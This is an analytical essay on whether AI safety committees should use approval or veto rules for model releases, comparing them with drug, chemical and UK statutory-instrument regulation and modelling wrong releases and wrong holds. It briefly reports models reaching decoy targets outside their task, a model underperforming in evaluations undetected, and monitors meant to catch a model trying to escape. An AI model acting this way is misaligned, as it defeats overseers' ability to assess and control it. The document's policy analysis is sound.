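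In further tests, Astra scored 100% at writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. These results led OpenAI to conclude on 1 September that Astra was Critical. The precaution was justified, because waiting for proof would have meant working with a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

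OpenAI then had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The burden of proof was again on the side that wanted release, because the framework required a finding that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation with decoy targets outside the assigned task, Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is high enough depends on the standard of evidence and who applies it, which putting the burden on the developer doesn't settle.

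Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025 and released its model Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below it. Opus 4 did better on some related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before.

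Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it added filters to block help with weapons and tightened security against theft of the model. It continued testing and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. The uncertainty changed the terms of the release but did not delay it, because Anthropic had prepared the safeguards in advance. Without them, the same rule would have required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic also had to determine that Opus 4 did not need the next, stricter level of protection.

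The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both put the burden of proof on the developer without depending on a board committee's approval. This supports the objection that the burden can be separated from the default. But a company can rewrite its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe.

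### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind requires one before some releases. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the argument must be defensible and specific to a context. A case for letting employees use a model in an isolated environment would not justify releasing it to the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

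A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check. To argue that employees can safely use a new model, for example, a developer might claim that the model follows its instructions, that it couldn't reach outside systems if it disobeyed, and that monitors would catch any attempt to do so. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a reviewer finds that nobody tested the monitors against a model trying to evade them, the developer has to fill that gap, even if the reviewer can't prove that the model will escape.

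Anyone making a safety case for launching Challenger would have had to claim that the joints would seal at about 26°F. Mulloy testified that the coldest test he knew of on the complete sealing system was at 40°F. Two tests at 30°F had used an O-ring in a test device instead of a real joint. If the burden of proof had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to close this gap in the evidence, and the engineers who pointed it out would not have needed to calculate the chance of failure.

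OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply this method to training runs. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, gives more details. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run.

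This proposal requires the training team to show that the run is safe, but it words the leaders' power as a veto. The article doesn't make clear whether the run waits for an answer or goes ahead if a leader never reads the team's case. Training does stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority security alert in time. The board's safety committee would have access to the cases, but the article mentions no vote for it.

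A written case can also become a formality. The certificates for Challenger put the burden of proof on the contractors, and the review paperwork was several inches thick, yet it didn't mention the O-ring problem. The dissenting report is OpenAI's best protection against this, since it gives one person the job of looking for what the written case left out. How well it works will depend on how independent that person is, because she would still be an employee reviewing colleagues' work.

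The guidelines also address approvals that outlast the conditions they were based on. If staff discover something that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must immediately start a plan to pause all affected training runs. A comparable rule at NASA would have suspended Thiokol's certificate of 9 January when the cold forecast arrived, and the launch would have needed a new one.

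By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training. The blogger thezvi doubted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the September guidelines would be sufficient, but thought that fully implementing them would be a very large improvement. The guidelines apply to training runs, so a safety committee that wanted the same burden of proof for launches would need a separate rule.

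## How each rule changes the rate of wrong releases and wrong holds

Under either rule, a committee will sometimes misjudge a model. A *wrong release* is the release of a model that should have been held, and a *wrong hold* is the holding of a model that should have been released. Switching from an approval rule to a veto rule causes more wrong releases and fewer wrong holds. The size of each change depends on how often the committee gives no answer.

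### The difference between the two release rates

Suppose an approval and an objection need the same number of votes, and this number is more than half the committee, so the members can't reach both. Let *s* be the probability that the committee does not act in time. When it does act, everyone votes, and the members approve with probability *a*, object with probability *o*, or fall short of both with probability *t*, where *a* + *o* + *t* = 1. In a committee of four that needs three votes, falling short of both means a 2–2 tie.

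Since a veto rule also lets out the models on which the committee ties or fails to act, the two release rates are:

release rate under approval = (1 − *s*)*a*

release rate under veto = *s* + (1 − *s*)(*a* + *t*)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the difference:

extra releases under veto = *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*

If a committee misses 10% of its deadlines and ties in 20% of its votes, 28 more models in every hundred would be released under a veto rule than under an approval rule (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28). A company could calculate this from its own minutes, without knowing which models were dangerous. To find out how many of the extra releases were wrong, it would need the rates of missed deadlines (*s*) and ties (*t*) separately for dangerous and safe models.

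The formula holds even if members don't vote independently. But it assumes that changing the rule doesn't change how they vote or whether they vote on time, which may not be true if the default affects what they get blamed for.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Four members vote independently, and either decision needs three votes. Each member opposes a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and supports a safe one with probability 0.8.

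Each of the four members votes to release a dangerous model with probability 0.3. The chance of exactly three yes votes is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0756, because any of the four members could be the one who objects. The chance of four yes votes is 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. An approval rule therefore releases the model 8.4% of the time. A veto rule also releases it on a two–two tie, which has probability 6 × 0.3² × 0.7² = 0.2646 because there are six ways to pick the two supporters. This raises the release rate to 34.8%.

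For a safe model, the probability of three yes votes is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096, and the probability of four is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, so the release rate under the approval rule is 81.9%. The veto rule also allows release on a tie, which has probability 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.1536, so its release rate is 97.3%.

Now let the committee miss one deadline in ten, so that *s* = 0.1.

| | Goes out under approval | Goes out under veto | Difference |
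|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, committee always acts | 8.4% | 34.8% | 26.5 points |
| Safe model, committee always acts | 81.9% | 97.3% | 15.4 points |
| Dangerous model, *s* = 0.1 | 7.5% | 41.3% | 33.8 points |
| Safe model, *s* = 0.1 | 73.7% | 97.6% | 23.8 points |

Most of the harm from the missed deadlines comes from releasing another 6.5% of dangerous models under the veto rule and holding another 8.2% of safe models under the approval rule.

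### When the extra holds are worth it

Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, so 1,000 models include 50 dangerous ones and 950 safe ones. With *s* = 0.1, the approval rule releases about 4 dangerous models and the veto rule releases about 21, so the approval rule prevents 17 wrong releases. But it also holds about 250 safe models, compared with 23 under the veto rule, or 226 more wrong holds. The approval rule is therefore better if a wrong release does more than about 13 times as much harm as a wrong hold (226 divided by 17, or 13.4 before rounding).

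The same calculation works for any numbers:

break-even ratio = (safe models ÷ dangerous models) × (difference for safe models ÷ difference for dangerous models)

Here that is 19 × 23.8 ÷ 33.8. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| The committee always acts | 11 |
| It fails to act half the time | 17 |
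| It fails to act on 30% of dangerous models but still 10% of safe ones | 9 |
| 1% of models are dangerous | 70 |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 3 |
| Members oppose a dangerous model with probability 0.9 | 31 |
| Members oppose a dangerous model with probability 0.5 | 10 |
| A fifth member joins and three votes are still enough | 19 |

The share of dangerous models matters most, and it is the number a company is least likely to know. If the company can't tell whether 1% or 20% of its models are dangerous, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 70.

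Missed deadlines push the ratio towards 19, the number of safe models for each dangerous one, because a committee that misses its deadline doesn't distinguish between the two. But the fourth row is probably more realistic, because models close to a danger threshold take longer to assess. A committee is therefore more likely to run out of time on a dangerous model than on a safe one, which favours an approval rule.

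The case for a veto rule is stronger when reviewers are more accurate. If each member spots danger 90% of the time, the committee seldom ties over a dangerous model, so the approval rule prevents fewer wrong releases. The veto rule would still release 14.7% of dangerous models. Ten of those percentage points come from missed deadlines, which better voting can't reduce. With five members and no absences, there are no ties, and the gap between the rules is *s*.

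The ratio easily exceeds 13 if the feared harm is a biological weapon and a hold costs a few weeks' revenue. That's less clear for a model whose worst likely failure is bad advice. This is a reason to limit an approval rule to models that have reached a danger threshold, as Google DeepMind's 2025 framework does.

### Two reviewers, or one

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off in business decisions by comparing two ways of organising a pair of reviewers. In a *hierarchy*, both must accept a project, and the second reviewer sees only what the first has accepted. In a *polyarchy*, one acceptance is enough, and the second reviewer sees only what the first has rejected.

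With the probabilities from the example, a hierarchy accepts 9% of dangerous models (0.3²) and 64% of safe ones (0.8²), while a polyarchy accepts 51% and 96%. The differences, 42 and 32 percentage points, equal the chances that the two reviewers disagree about a dangerous model and about a safe one. This is the earlier formula with *s* set to zero and a disagreement in place of a tie. A hierarchy is in effect an approval rule for two people, and a polyarchy is a veto rule under which both must object to block a release.

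The order of review also affects the workload. A safe model needs 1.8 reviews on average in the hierarchy and 1.2 in the polyarchy, because most safe models pass the first reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the hierarchy also causes the longest delays. A committee whose members all review at once is the quickest but uses the most reviewer time.

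In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz extend the analysis to committees of any size and consider how many yes votes a project should need. The tied models in the example illustrate their reasoning, assuming the committee always acts. Out of 1,000 models, about 13 dangerous ones and 146 safe ones end in a tie. Releasing all of them does more harm than good if a wrong release is more than 11 times as harmful as a wrong hold (146 ÷ 13.2), and the committee should then require a third yes vote. Applying the same condition to the other vote counts gives the best number of yes votes to require for each range of relative harm.

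| Cost of a wrong release ÷ cost of a wrong hold | Best number of yes votes out of four |
|---|---|
| 1.2 to 11 | Two |
| 11 to 103 | Three |
| 103 to 961 | Four |
| Over 961 | None is enough: hold everything |

A veto rule that requires three objections to block a release lets a model out whenever two members support it, so it corresponds to the "two" row. The approval rule corresponds to the "three" row. A company that considers a wrong release several hundred times as bad as a wrong hold should therefore want unanimity, which is stricter than the approval rule in the example.

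Sah and Stiglitz also give a reason why votes might stay the same when the rule changes. If each member accepts good projects more than half the time and bad ones less than half, and all of them want the best outcome, nobody gains by voting the opposite of what her evidence suggests. The example meets that condition. But the proof only compares following the evidence with reversing it. It doesn't cover a member who always votes no because she expects the others to be too lenient.

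### Reviewers who see the same evidence

The example's least realistic assumption is that the four members err independently. In practice they would all read the same file, so if the tests missed a dangerous ability, all four would miss it too.

Condorcet's jury theorem says that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, instead assume that jurors share a body of evidence and are independent only in how they interpret it. Adding jurors then averages out their misreadings but can't correct misleading evidence, so the majority's reliability can approach but not exceed the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

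Their model can be added to the example. Suppose that the file on a dangerous model points to danger 80% of the time, and that each member reads any file correctly with probability 5/6. Each member still opposes a dangerous model 70% of the time (0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7), so individually they are as good as before. If the committee always acts, the results for dangerous models are:

| | Goes out under approval | Goes out under veto | Ties |
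|---|---|---|---|
| Members err independently | 8.4% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| Members share one file | 18.7% | 30.2% | 11.6% |
| Members always vote alike | 30% | 30% | 0% |

Shared evidence more than doubles wrong releases under the approval rule. It slightly reduces them under the veto rule, because members who think alike are more likely to raise three objections when the file points to danger. The two rules therefore give more similar results, and if the members always vote alike, the only remaining difference is *s*.

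So an approval rule protects less than the example with independent members suggests. When the committee votes, the rule's advantage comes from disagreement among the members, and they disagree less when they all read the same file. Its advantage when the committee fails to act stays the same.

Adding more directors who read the same file would help little. With a hundred of them, about 20% of dangerous models would still be released under majority voting, because 20% of the files are misleading. The jury theorem requires each juror to have separate evidence, and the nearest equivalent for AI is an outside assessor who runs different tests. But a model that, like GPT-6 Astra, can underperform in evaluations without being detected might fool every assessor in the same way.

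### When the developer decides how much to test

So far the developer has only handed over a file and waited, but a real developer chooses which tests to run and when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant who pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result and use it to update their shared estimate of the probability that the product is good. The applicant keeps testing until the estimate is high enough for approval or so low that further tests aren't worth paying for.

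The outcome depends on who can end the testing. In the first of three arrangements, the applicant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. The evaluator approves it if the expected gain at least equals the expected loss, so the applicant stops testing as soon as the results reach that point.

If approving a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, a committee will approve a model once it is 98% sure that the model is safe (50 ÷ 51). Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, so the committee starts out 95% sure. If tests are free and instant, the developer can keep testing each model until the estimate reaches 98% or the model proves dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the developer drops 31 dangerous ones and submits 969, of which 19 are dangerous, and the committee approves them all. The committee has read the evidence correctly, but the good done by the 950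 safe releases only equals the harm done by the 19 dangerous ones, so holding every model would have worked equally well.

In the second arrangement, the evaluator can keep sending the applicant back for more tests, and it asks for many because it doesn't pay for them. This reduces wrong releases, but it also makes the applicant give up sooner on products that test badly at first, some of which are good. In the third, the evaluator commits in advance to a fixed standard. Henry and Ottaviani show that the best standard to announce is lower than the one the evaluator would insist on case by case, because a lower standard keeps the applicant testing. The rates of wrong releases and wrong holds are both between those of the other two arrangements, and the applicant and the evaluator both do at least as well as in the second.

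All three arrangements are approval rules, since nothing is released without the evaluator's approval, so the model's lesson for a safety committee is about requests for more data. Under a veto rule with a deadline that no request can extend, the committee is in the same position as the evaluator in the first arrangement and must decide on whatever evidence the developer had when it chose to stop testing. The veto rule also allows releases when the committee misses the deadline. An approval rule lets the committee withhold approval until it gets more tests. A published safety framework could supply the commitment of the third arrangement, but only if developers believe that the standard will still apply when they finish testing.

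Henry and Ottaviani find that whether the evaluator or the applicant should have control depends on how expensive research is and how much harm delay does. If tests are free and nobody minds waiting, a committed evaluator makes no errors of either kind. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, leaving the applicant in charge produces a higher combined payoff for the two parties, because the evaluator ignores the burden its demands place on the applicant. That payoff leaves out everyone else. For an AI release, it reflects harm to the people a dangerous model could hurt only to the extent that the committee treats their losses as its own. If the committee undervalues those losses, the case for leaving the developer in charge is weaker.

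The model also assumes that the applicant reports its results honestly. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample and so win approval. They behaved largely as theory predicted, but the participants playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions, so a committee may not discount selected test results by the right amount.

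### What can be undone

Nobody knows these probabilities for real AI releases. The example can show the direction in which each assumption changes the result, but its 13 to 1 ratio is not an estimate for any company.

It also treats every decision as final, but a held model can be voted on again. If the committee in the example votes afresh each month under the approval rule, only about 2% of safe models are still waiting after three meetings. Most wrong holds then delay release by a month or two, which makes them less harmful and favours the approval rule. But a dangerous model also gets three votes, which raises its chance of release from 7.5% to 21%. After a year of monthly votes, the chance is 61%. These figures assume that each vote is independent of the last, so they overstate the effect of repeated votes if members remember why they voted no. Requiring new evidence or new safeguards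 for each resubmission would also reduce that effect.

Some releases can be reversed too. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds withdrawal to the earlier model, which had treated approval as irreversible. Public use provides more evidence after release, and the regulator withdraws the product if the estimated probability that it is good falls far enough. Harm can occur while this evidence accumulates. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) considers activities that are costly to undo and finds that a regulator should sometimes promise not to reopen its decision.

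A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or restrict it. Suppose that a wrong release would do 50 times as much harm as a wrong hold if it were permanent, but monitoring lets the developer stop the problem after a fifth of that harm. The ratio drops to 10, below the break-even point of 13, so the veto rule is better. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them because anyone may have a copy, so the ratio stays at 50. On these numbers, a company would do best with a veto rule for offering the model as a service and an approval rule for publishing its weights.

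## Approval and notify-and-wait rules for drugs, chemicals and legislation

Governments have used both approval rules and veto rules for decades, and the US Congress has twice replaced one with the other, for medicines in 1962 and for new industrial chemicals in 2016. *Premarket approval* is an approval rule under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator approves it. *Notify-and-wait* is a veto rule under which the maker gives notice, waits a fixed time and may proceed if the regulator hasn't objected. The two switches are the closest thing to experiments on changing what happens when the regulator doesn't act, although Congress changed other things at the same time.

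### Thalidomide and the 60-day wait

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 set up a notify-and-wait system. A company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its new drug was safe, but if the FDA didn't act within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs at the agency, recalled that at least one drug went on sale this way, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

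On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that also relieved nausea in pregnancy. West German pharmacies had sold it without a prescription since 1957. Warsh (2018) explains that the application looked routine because Merrell had included glowing reports from Europe, so the FDA gave it to Frances Kelsey, its newest medical officer. It was her second application, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), and her supervisors expected "no problems with sleeping pills".

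On 10 November, just before the 60 days ran out, Kelsey wrote to Merrell that its application was incomplete. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* lists her reasons: the animal and human studies had gaps, Merrell hadn't looked at long-term safety, and parts of the file were inconsistent or confusing. Her letter restarted the 60 days. Kelsey had neither approved nor rejected the drug, although Smithsonian Magazine describes the letter as a rejection.

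In December, a British medical journal published reports of painful nerve inflammation in patients taking thalidomide. Kelsey kept asking for evidence, which restarted the review clock several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Merrell's representatives phoned her, sent memos and complained to her superiors. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* reports that the company called her complaints "slightly libelous". By November 1961, reports had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it came off the German market. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later, a year and a half after filing it. By then, thalidomide had harmed thousands of babies in other countries.

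Kelsey made a veto rule work like an approval rule by repeatedly asking Merrell for data, but she had to write before every deadline. Under an approval rule, thalidomide would have stayed off the market even if she had done nothing. She was also new and had no backlog, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A reviewer with dozens of files might have missed a deadline, and one who trusted the European reports might not have written at all.

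The burden of proof also helped Kelsey. The 1938 Act required a drug's maker to show that it was safe, so she could delay a drug solely because the evidence had gaps. If she had needed evidence of danger, she would have had little in November 1960, because the reports of nerve damage came out only after the first 60 days had ended.

The case doesn't show how often the old default let dangerous drugs through. It became famous because the reviewer acted, and a drug that reached the market on day 60 without a proper review would have attracted much less notice.

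### Approval for sale, notice for trials

In 1962, Congress began requiring the FDA to approve a drug before anyone could sell it. The law still gave the FDA a deadline, but a drug stays off the market if the agency misses it. The maker must provide substantial evidence that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe.

The effect of the 1962 change in the default is hard to isolate because drugmakers also had to start proving that their drugs worked. That proof takes larger and longer trials, so either change or both could have caused any slowdown in new drugs after 1962. The thalidomide case doesn't show which default is better either, because the old rule did keep the drug off the US market.

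The 1962 law also regulated trials. Before then, a company could give doctors an unapproved drug to test without telling the FDA. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors this way while Kelsey's review kept it out of pharmacies. Today a company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days. The trial may begin after that unless the FDA orders a *clinical hold*. The FDA therefore uses a veto rule for the first trial and an approval rule for sale.

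One reason for the difference is the number of people at risk. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers, doctors watch them closely, and the FDA can order a hold after the trial has started. A drug on general sale may reach millions of people before anyone notices a rare side effect. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a veto rule did better when the developer could stop the harm early.

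Nobody has human data on a drug before its first human trial, so a regulator that required strong evidence of safety in people at that stage would prevent companies from collecting it.

Trials are subject to an approval rule as well as the FDA's veto rule, because every trial plan also needs approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee often based at the hospital or university running the trial. If the board doesn't answer, the trial can't start, even if the FDA's 30-day wait has passed without an objection. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by using a veto rule for access by a few outside testers and an approval rule for general release. If it copied only the 30-day wait, it would leave out the equivalent of the board's approval.

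### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 used notify-and-wait for new industrial chemicals. A company sent the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a notice and could start production after 90 days unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. On 22 June 2016, Congress switched to an approval rule. EPA must now make a finding about each new chemical's risk, and take any action the finding requires, before production can begin.

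Under the old rule, EPA made a formal finding on only about 20% of notices. It "dropped" the other 80% from review and let the chemicals go to market, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Some of these chemicals presumably looked harmless to EPA's scientists, while others may have received little attention. The figures don't distinguish between the two groups because a chemical could go to market without a finding.

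The totals below come from that page and from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*.

| | 1979 to June 2016 | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If EPA is silent for 90 days | Production may start | Production must wait |
| EPA issued an order restricting or blocking the chemical | 4% (1,729 of 40,151 notices) | 45% (1,024 of 2,267 completed cases) |
| The company withdrew its notice | 5%, in the face of EPA action (2,082) | 21%, for any reason (466) |
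| EPA made a finding and allowed the chemical without restrictions | No total given | 34% (777) |

The share of notices that ended in an order rose about tenfold. This overstates the change, because EPA also had a milder tool, a rule requiring companies to notify it before they put a chemical to a significant new use. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, companies sent 1,883 notices, and EPA issued 383 of these rules after reviewing notices. Even so, orders went from uncommon to the most frequent result.

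Outright refusals are rare under the new rule too. Only 23 of the 1,024 orders kept a chemical off the market, at least until the company had done more tests, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those 23. EPA usually allows production on conditions, such as a limit on the amount a company may make.

The earlier formula for the difference between the two release rates would have forecast this case poorly, because it assumes that reviewers behave the same way under either rule. If EPA had kept making findings on only a fifth of notices, the approval rule would have kept the other four-fifths off the market. Instead, the agency tried to decide every case, which by its own account increased its work roughly fivefold. Most companies eventually got an answer, so the main drawback of the new default was delay.

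EPA applied the new law to reviews already under way, so more than 330 had to start again. *EPA Confirms It Will Regulate Most New Chemicals*, a law firm's article, puts the queue at about 600 by January 2017. The number of notices under review fell to 204 in January 2021 and rose to 361 in June 2023, according to the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association. EPA counted 427 in April 2025, about two years' work at the rate it had been finishing cases.

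The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that between 2017 and 2022, EPA typically finished less than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. In each of those years, more than half of the completed reviews had taken over 180 days. A tenth of the notices that companies sent in 2018 were still under review in May 2022.

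Besides changing the default, the new law requires EPA to issue an order whenever it lacks enough information to evaluate a chemical, as the Environmental Defense Fund's article *Pace and outcomes of EPA new chemical reviews* points out. Under the old law, missing information had usually worked in the company's favour. The rise in orders may therefore be due more to this requirement than to the end of automatic release.

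EPA's yearly figures suggest that restrictions on chemicals depend mainly on the standard the agency applies, and delays on the requirement that it decide every case. Of the chemicals on which it made a finding, EPA allowed 22% without restrictions in fiscal 2017, 77% in fiscal 2019 and 19% in fiscal 2023. Congress didn't amend the rule in between, so these changes must have come from how EPA applied the law or from which chemicals companies submitted. Even in the lenient year of 2019, 69% of completed reviews had taken more than 180 days, though some had been waiting since the law changed.

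### How industry and environmental groups read the numbers

The chemical industry treats the backlog as proof that the approval rule has failed. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) reports that 416 of the 453 new chemicals under review in May 2026 were past the 90-day deadline, and 307 had waited more than a year. According to Manufacturing Dive, the council's president told Congress that 70% of surveyed members had chosen to launch products outside the United States because of problems with the reviews. Industry representatives also told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so slow reviews can prolong exposure to older, more dangerous chemicals.

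The industry's best argument is that some new chemicals would replace riskier ones, so wrongly holding them back can harm health as well as profits. In 2022, the official who ran EPA's chemicals office agreed that reviews had delayed new chemicals and that companies sometimes design new chemicals to replace riskier ones. But the industry hasn't shown how many of the chemicals awaiting a decision would do this.

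The council also points to a fall in applications. By EPA's count, companies filed 589 ordinary notices for new chemicals in fiscal 2015 and 167 in fiscal 2024. The new default probably discouraged some companies from filing, but the sharpest drop, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, when a new fee schedule took effect, so fees may explain part of the decline.

Environmental groups interpret the same record differently. One told GAO that the law exists to ensure a thorough review before chemicals enter commerce, so speed is the wrong measure. The group also said companies could shorten the wait by sending complete information at the start. The Environmental Defense Fund saw the early increase in orders as a sign that the law was working as Congress intended.

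The two sides also disagree about the cause of the restrictions. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, blamed vague phrases in the law, such as "may present unreasonable risk." He said they lead EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, including biodegradable ones that pose little danger, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The draft bill under discussion was meant to loosen that standard. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* quotes Michal Freedhoff, a former head of EPA's chemicals office, who warned that the changes would let some chemicals reach the market without a review. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according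 to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

The figures from both sides measure delays and restrictions, not how many harmful chemicals the old rule let through or the new one stopped. They show that the switch changed what happened to new chemicals, but not whether it reduced total harm.

### Statutory instruments in the UK

The UK Parliament uses both rules. Acts of Parliament often let ministers fill in details through *statutory instruments*. Under the *affirmative procedure*, an instrument needs Parliament's approval, usually from both Houses. Under the *negative procedure*, it becomes or remains law unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days. About three-quarters of the instruments laid before Parliament in a normal session follow the negative procedure, according to the Hansard Society's *In the rush to prepare for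 Brexit parliamentary scrutiny will suffer*.

Parliament hardly ever rejects an instrument of either kind. Hodder Education's *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, who counted 17 rejections among 170,000 instruments between 1950 and 2016, or one in 10,000. The rate is somewhat higher among instruments that Parliament could have rejected, because the total includes some that need no parliamentary scrutiny. The House of Commons last annulled a negative instrument in 1979, according to UK Parliament's *Negative procedure*.

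Hansard (2002) lists one House of Lords rejection under the negative procedure and two under the affirmative, which is too few to compare rates. Two of the three came in 2000, when the Lords rejected one negative and one affirmative instrument about elections to the new Greater London Authority, so the procedure made no difference to the result there once the Lords had decided to object.

When reviewers almost always agree with the proposer, changing the default changes few final outcomes, but it can still change who has to act. The government has to find time for a vote to get an affirmative instrument approved. Under the negative procedure, objectors need time for a debate, and the government largely controls the time available in the Commons. A motion from the official opposition is likely to get a debate, while one from an ordinary member probably won't unless many others support it.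 Fox and Fowler (2021), in *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*, argue that this control undermines members' role in scrutinising negative instruments. A company could create the same problem by giving its safety committee a veto and letting management set the committee's agenda.

Compulsory votes also take up parliamentary time. By early 2019, the government had so far laid 442 instruments for Brexit, of which 245 were affirmative. The Hansard Society counted 118 that still needed a Commons debate of up to 90 minutes each. Vangimalla and West (2022), in *Living on a prayer (motion)*, found from the lengths of debates that members probably scrutinise instruments more meaningfully when they choose to debate them than when they have to. Part of that difference must arise because members choose to debate the instruments that worry them.

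For some Brexit instruments, Parliament tried a mixture of the two rules. Under a 2018 Act, when ministers proposed to use the negative procedure, committees in both Houses assessed whether the instrument should move to the affirmative one, as the Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* describes. A safety committee could sort minor model updates from major ones in this way, but the sorting has to be independent of the proposer. By contrast, the government itself could choose the procedure for certain instruments made under the European Communities Act 1972, according to *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure.

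Parliament has more influence than its rejections suggest, because ministers may drop or rewrite an instrument they expect Parliament to reject. But Parliament generally can't amend an instrument, so members who dislike one detail must accept or reject the whole. EPA, by contrast, can allow a chemical subject to conditions, which probably explains why its approval rule changed so many outcomes with so few refusals. This suggests that a safety committee will use its power more often if it can require changes to a release as well as block it.

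### Staff, data and the clock

The shift to approval had the largest effect where reviewers had too few staff to examine everything. A shortage of scientists, which hadn't held up production under the old chemicals rule, created a queue under the new one. In 2022 EPA's chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated it needed 374. At one point the division for new chemicals had only two people to assess risks to human health, and late in 2021 its computer system was unusable for about two weeks.

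Delays under an approval rule should lead to more reviewers, but the chemicals record shows this can take a long time. EPA says its funding for this work stayed roughly level for more than six years after the switch to an approval rule. Congress expected company fees to cover up to a quarter of the costs, but the first fee rule brought in far less. Freedhoff told the Senate that about 25% of EPA's staff had left in the year to March 2026. Companies facing a queue can also lobby for a weaker law instead of a larger agency. An AI company's managers control the money for reviewers directly, so they could fix a shortage faster than Congress did, but they could also change the rule faster.

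The power to demand data matters at least as much as the default. The 1938 drug law and the 1976 chemicals law both let a product go on sale unless the agency acted in time, but the drug law required the maker to show safety. Companies did not have to test new chemicals before notifying EPA, and they generally didn't, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). EPA had to predict toxicity from models, and GAO concluded that its reviews gave "limited assurance" of finding the risks in time. Kelsey could delay a drug because the file was incomplete, but an EPA reviewer with an equally thin file had 90 days to find a risk.

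Reviewers can still lack data under an approval rule. EPA says companies often send information late, so its scientists have to redo assessments, adding months to a review. In Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*, Kyla Bennett of the watchdog group PEER says reviewers sometimes receive only a chemical's name and the abstract of one industry study. Of the 427 notices under review in April 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to provide information or sign an order.

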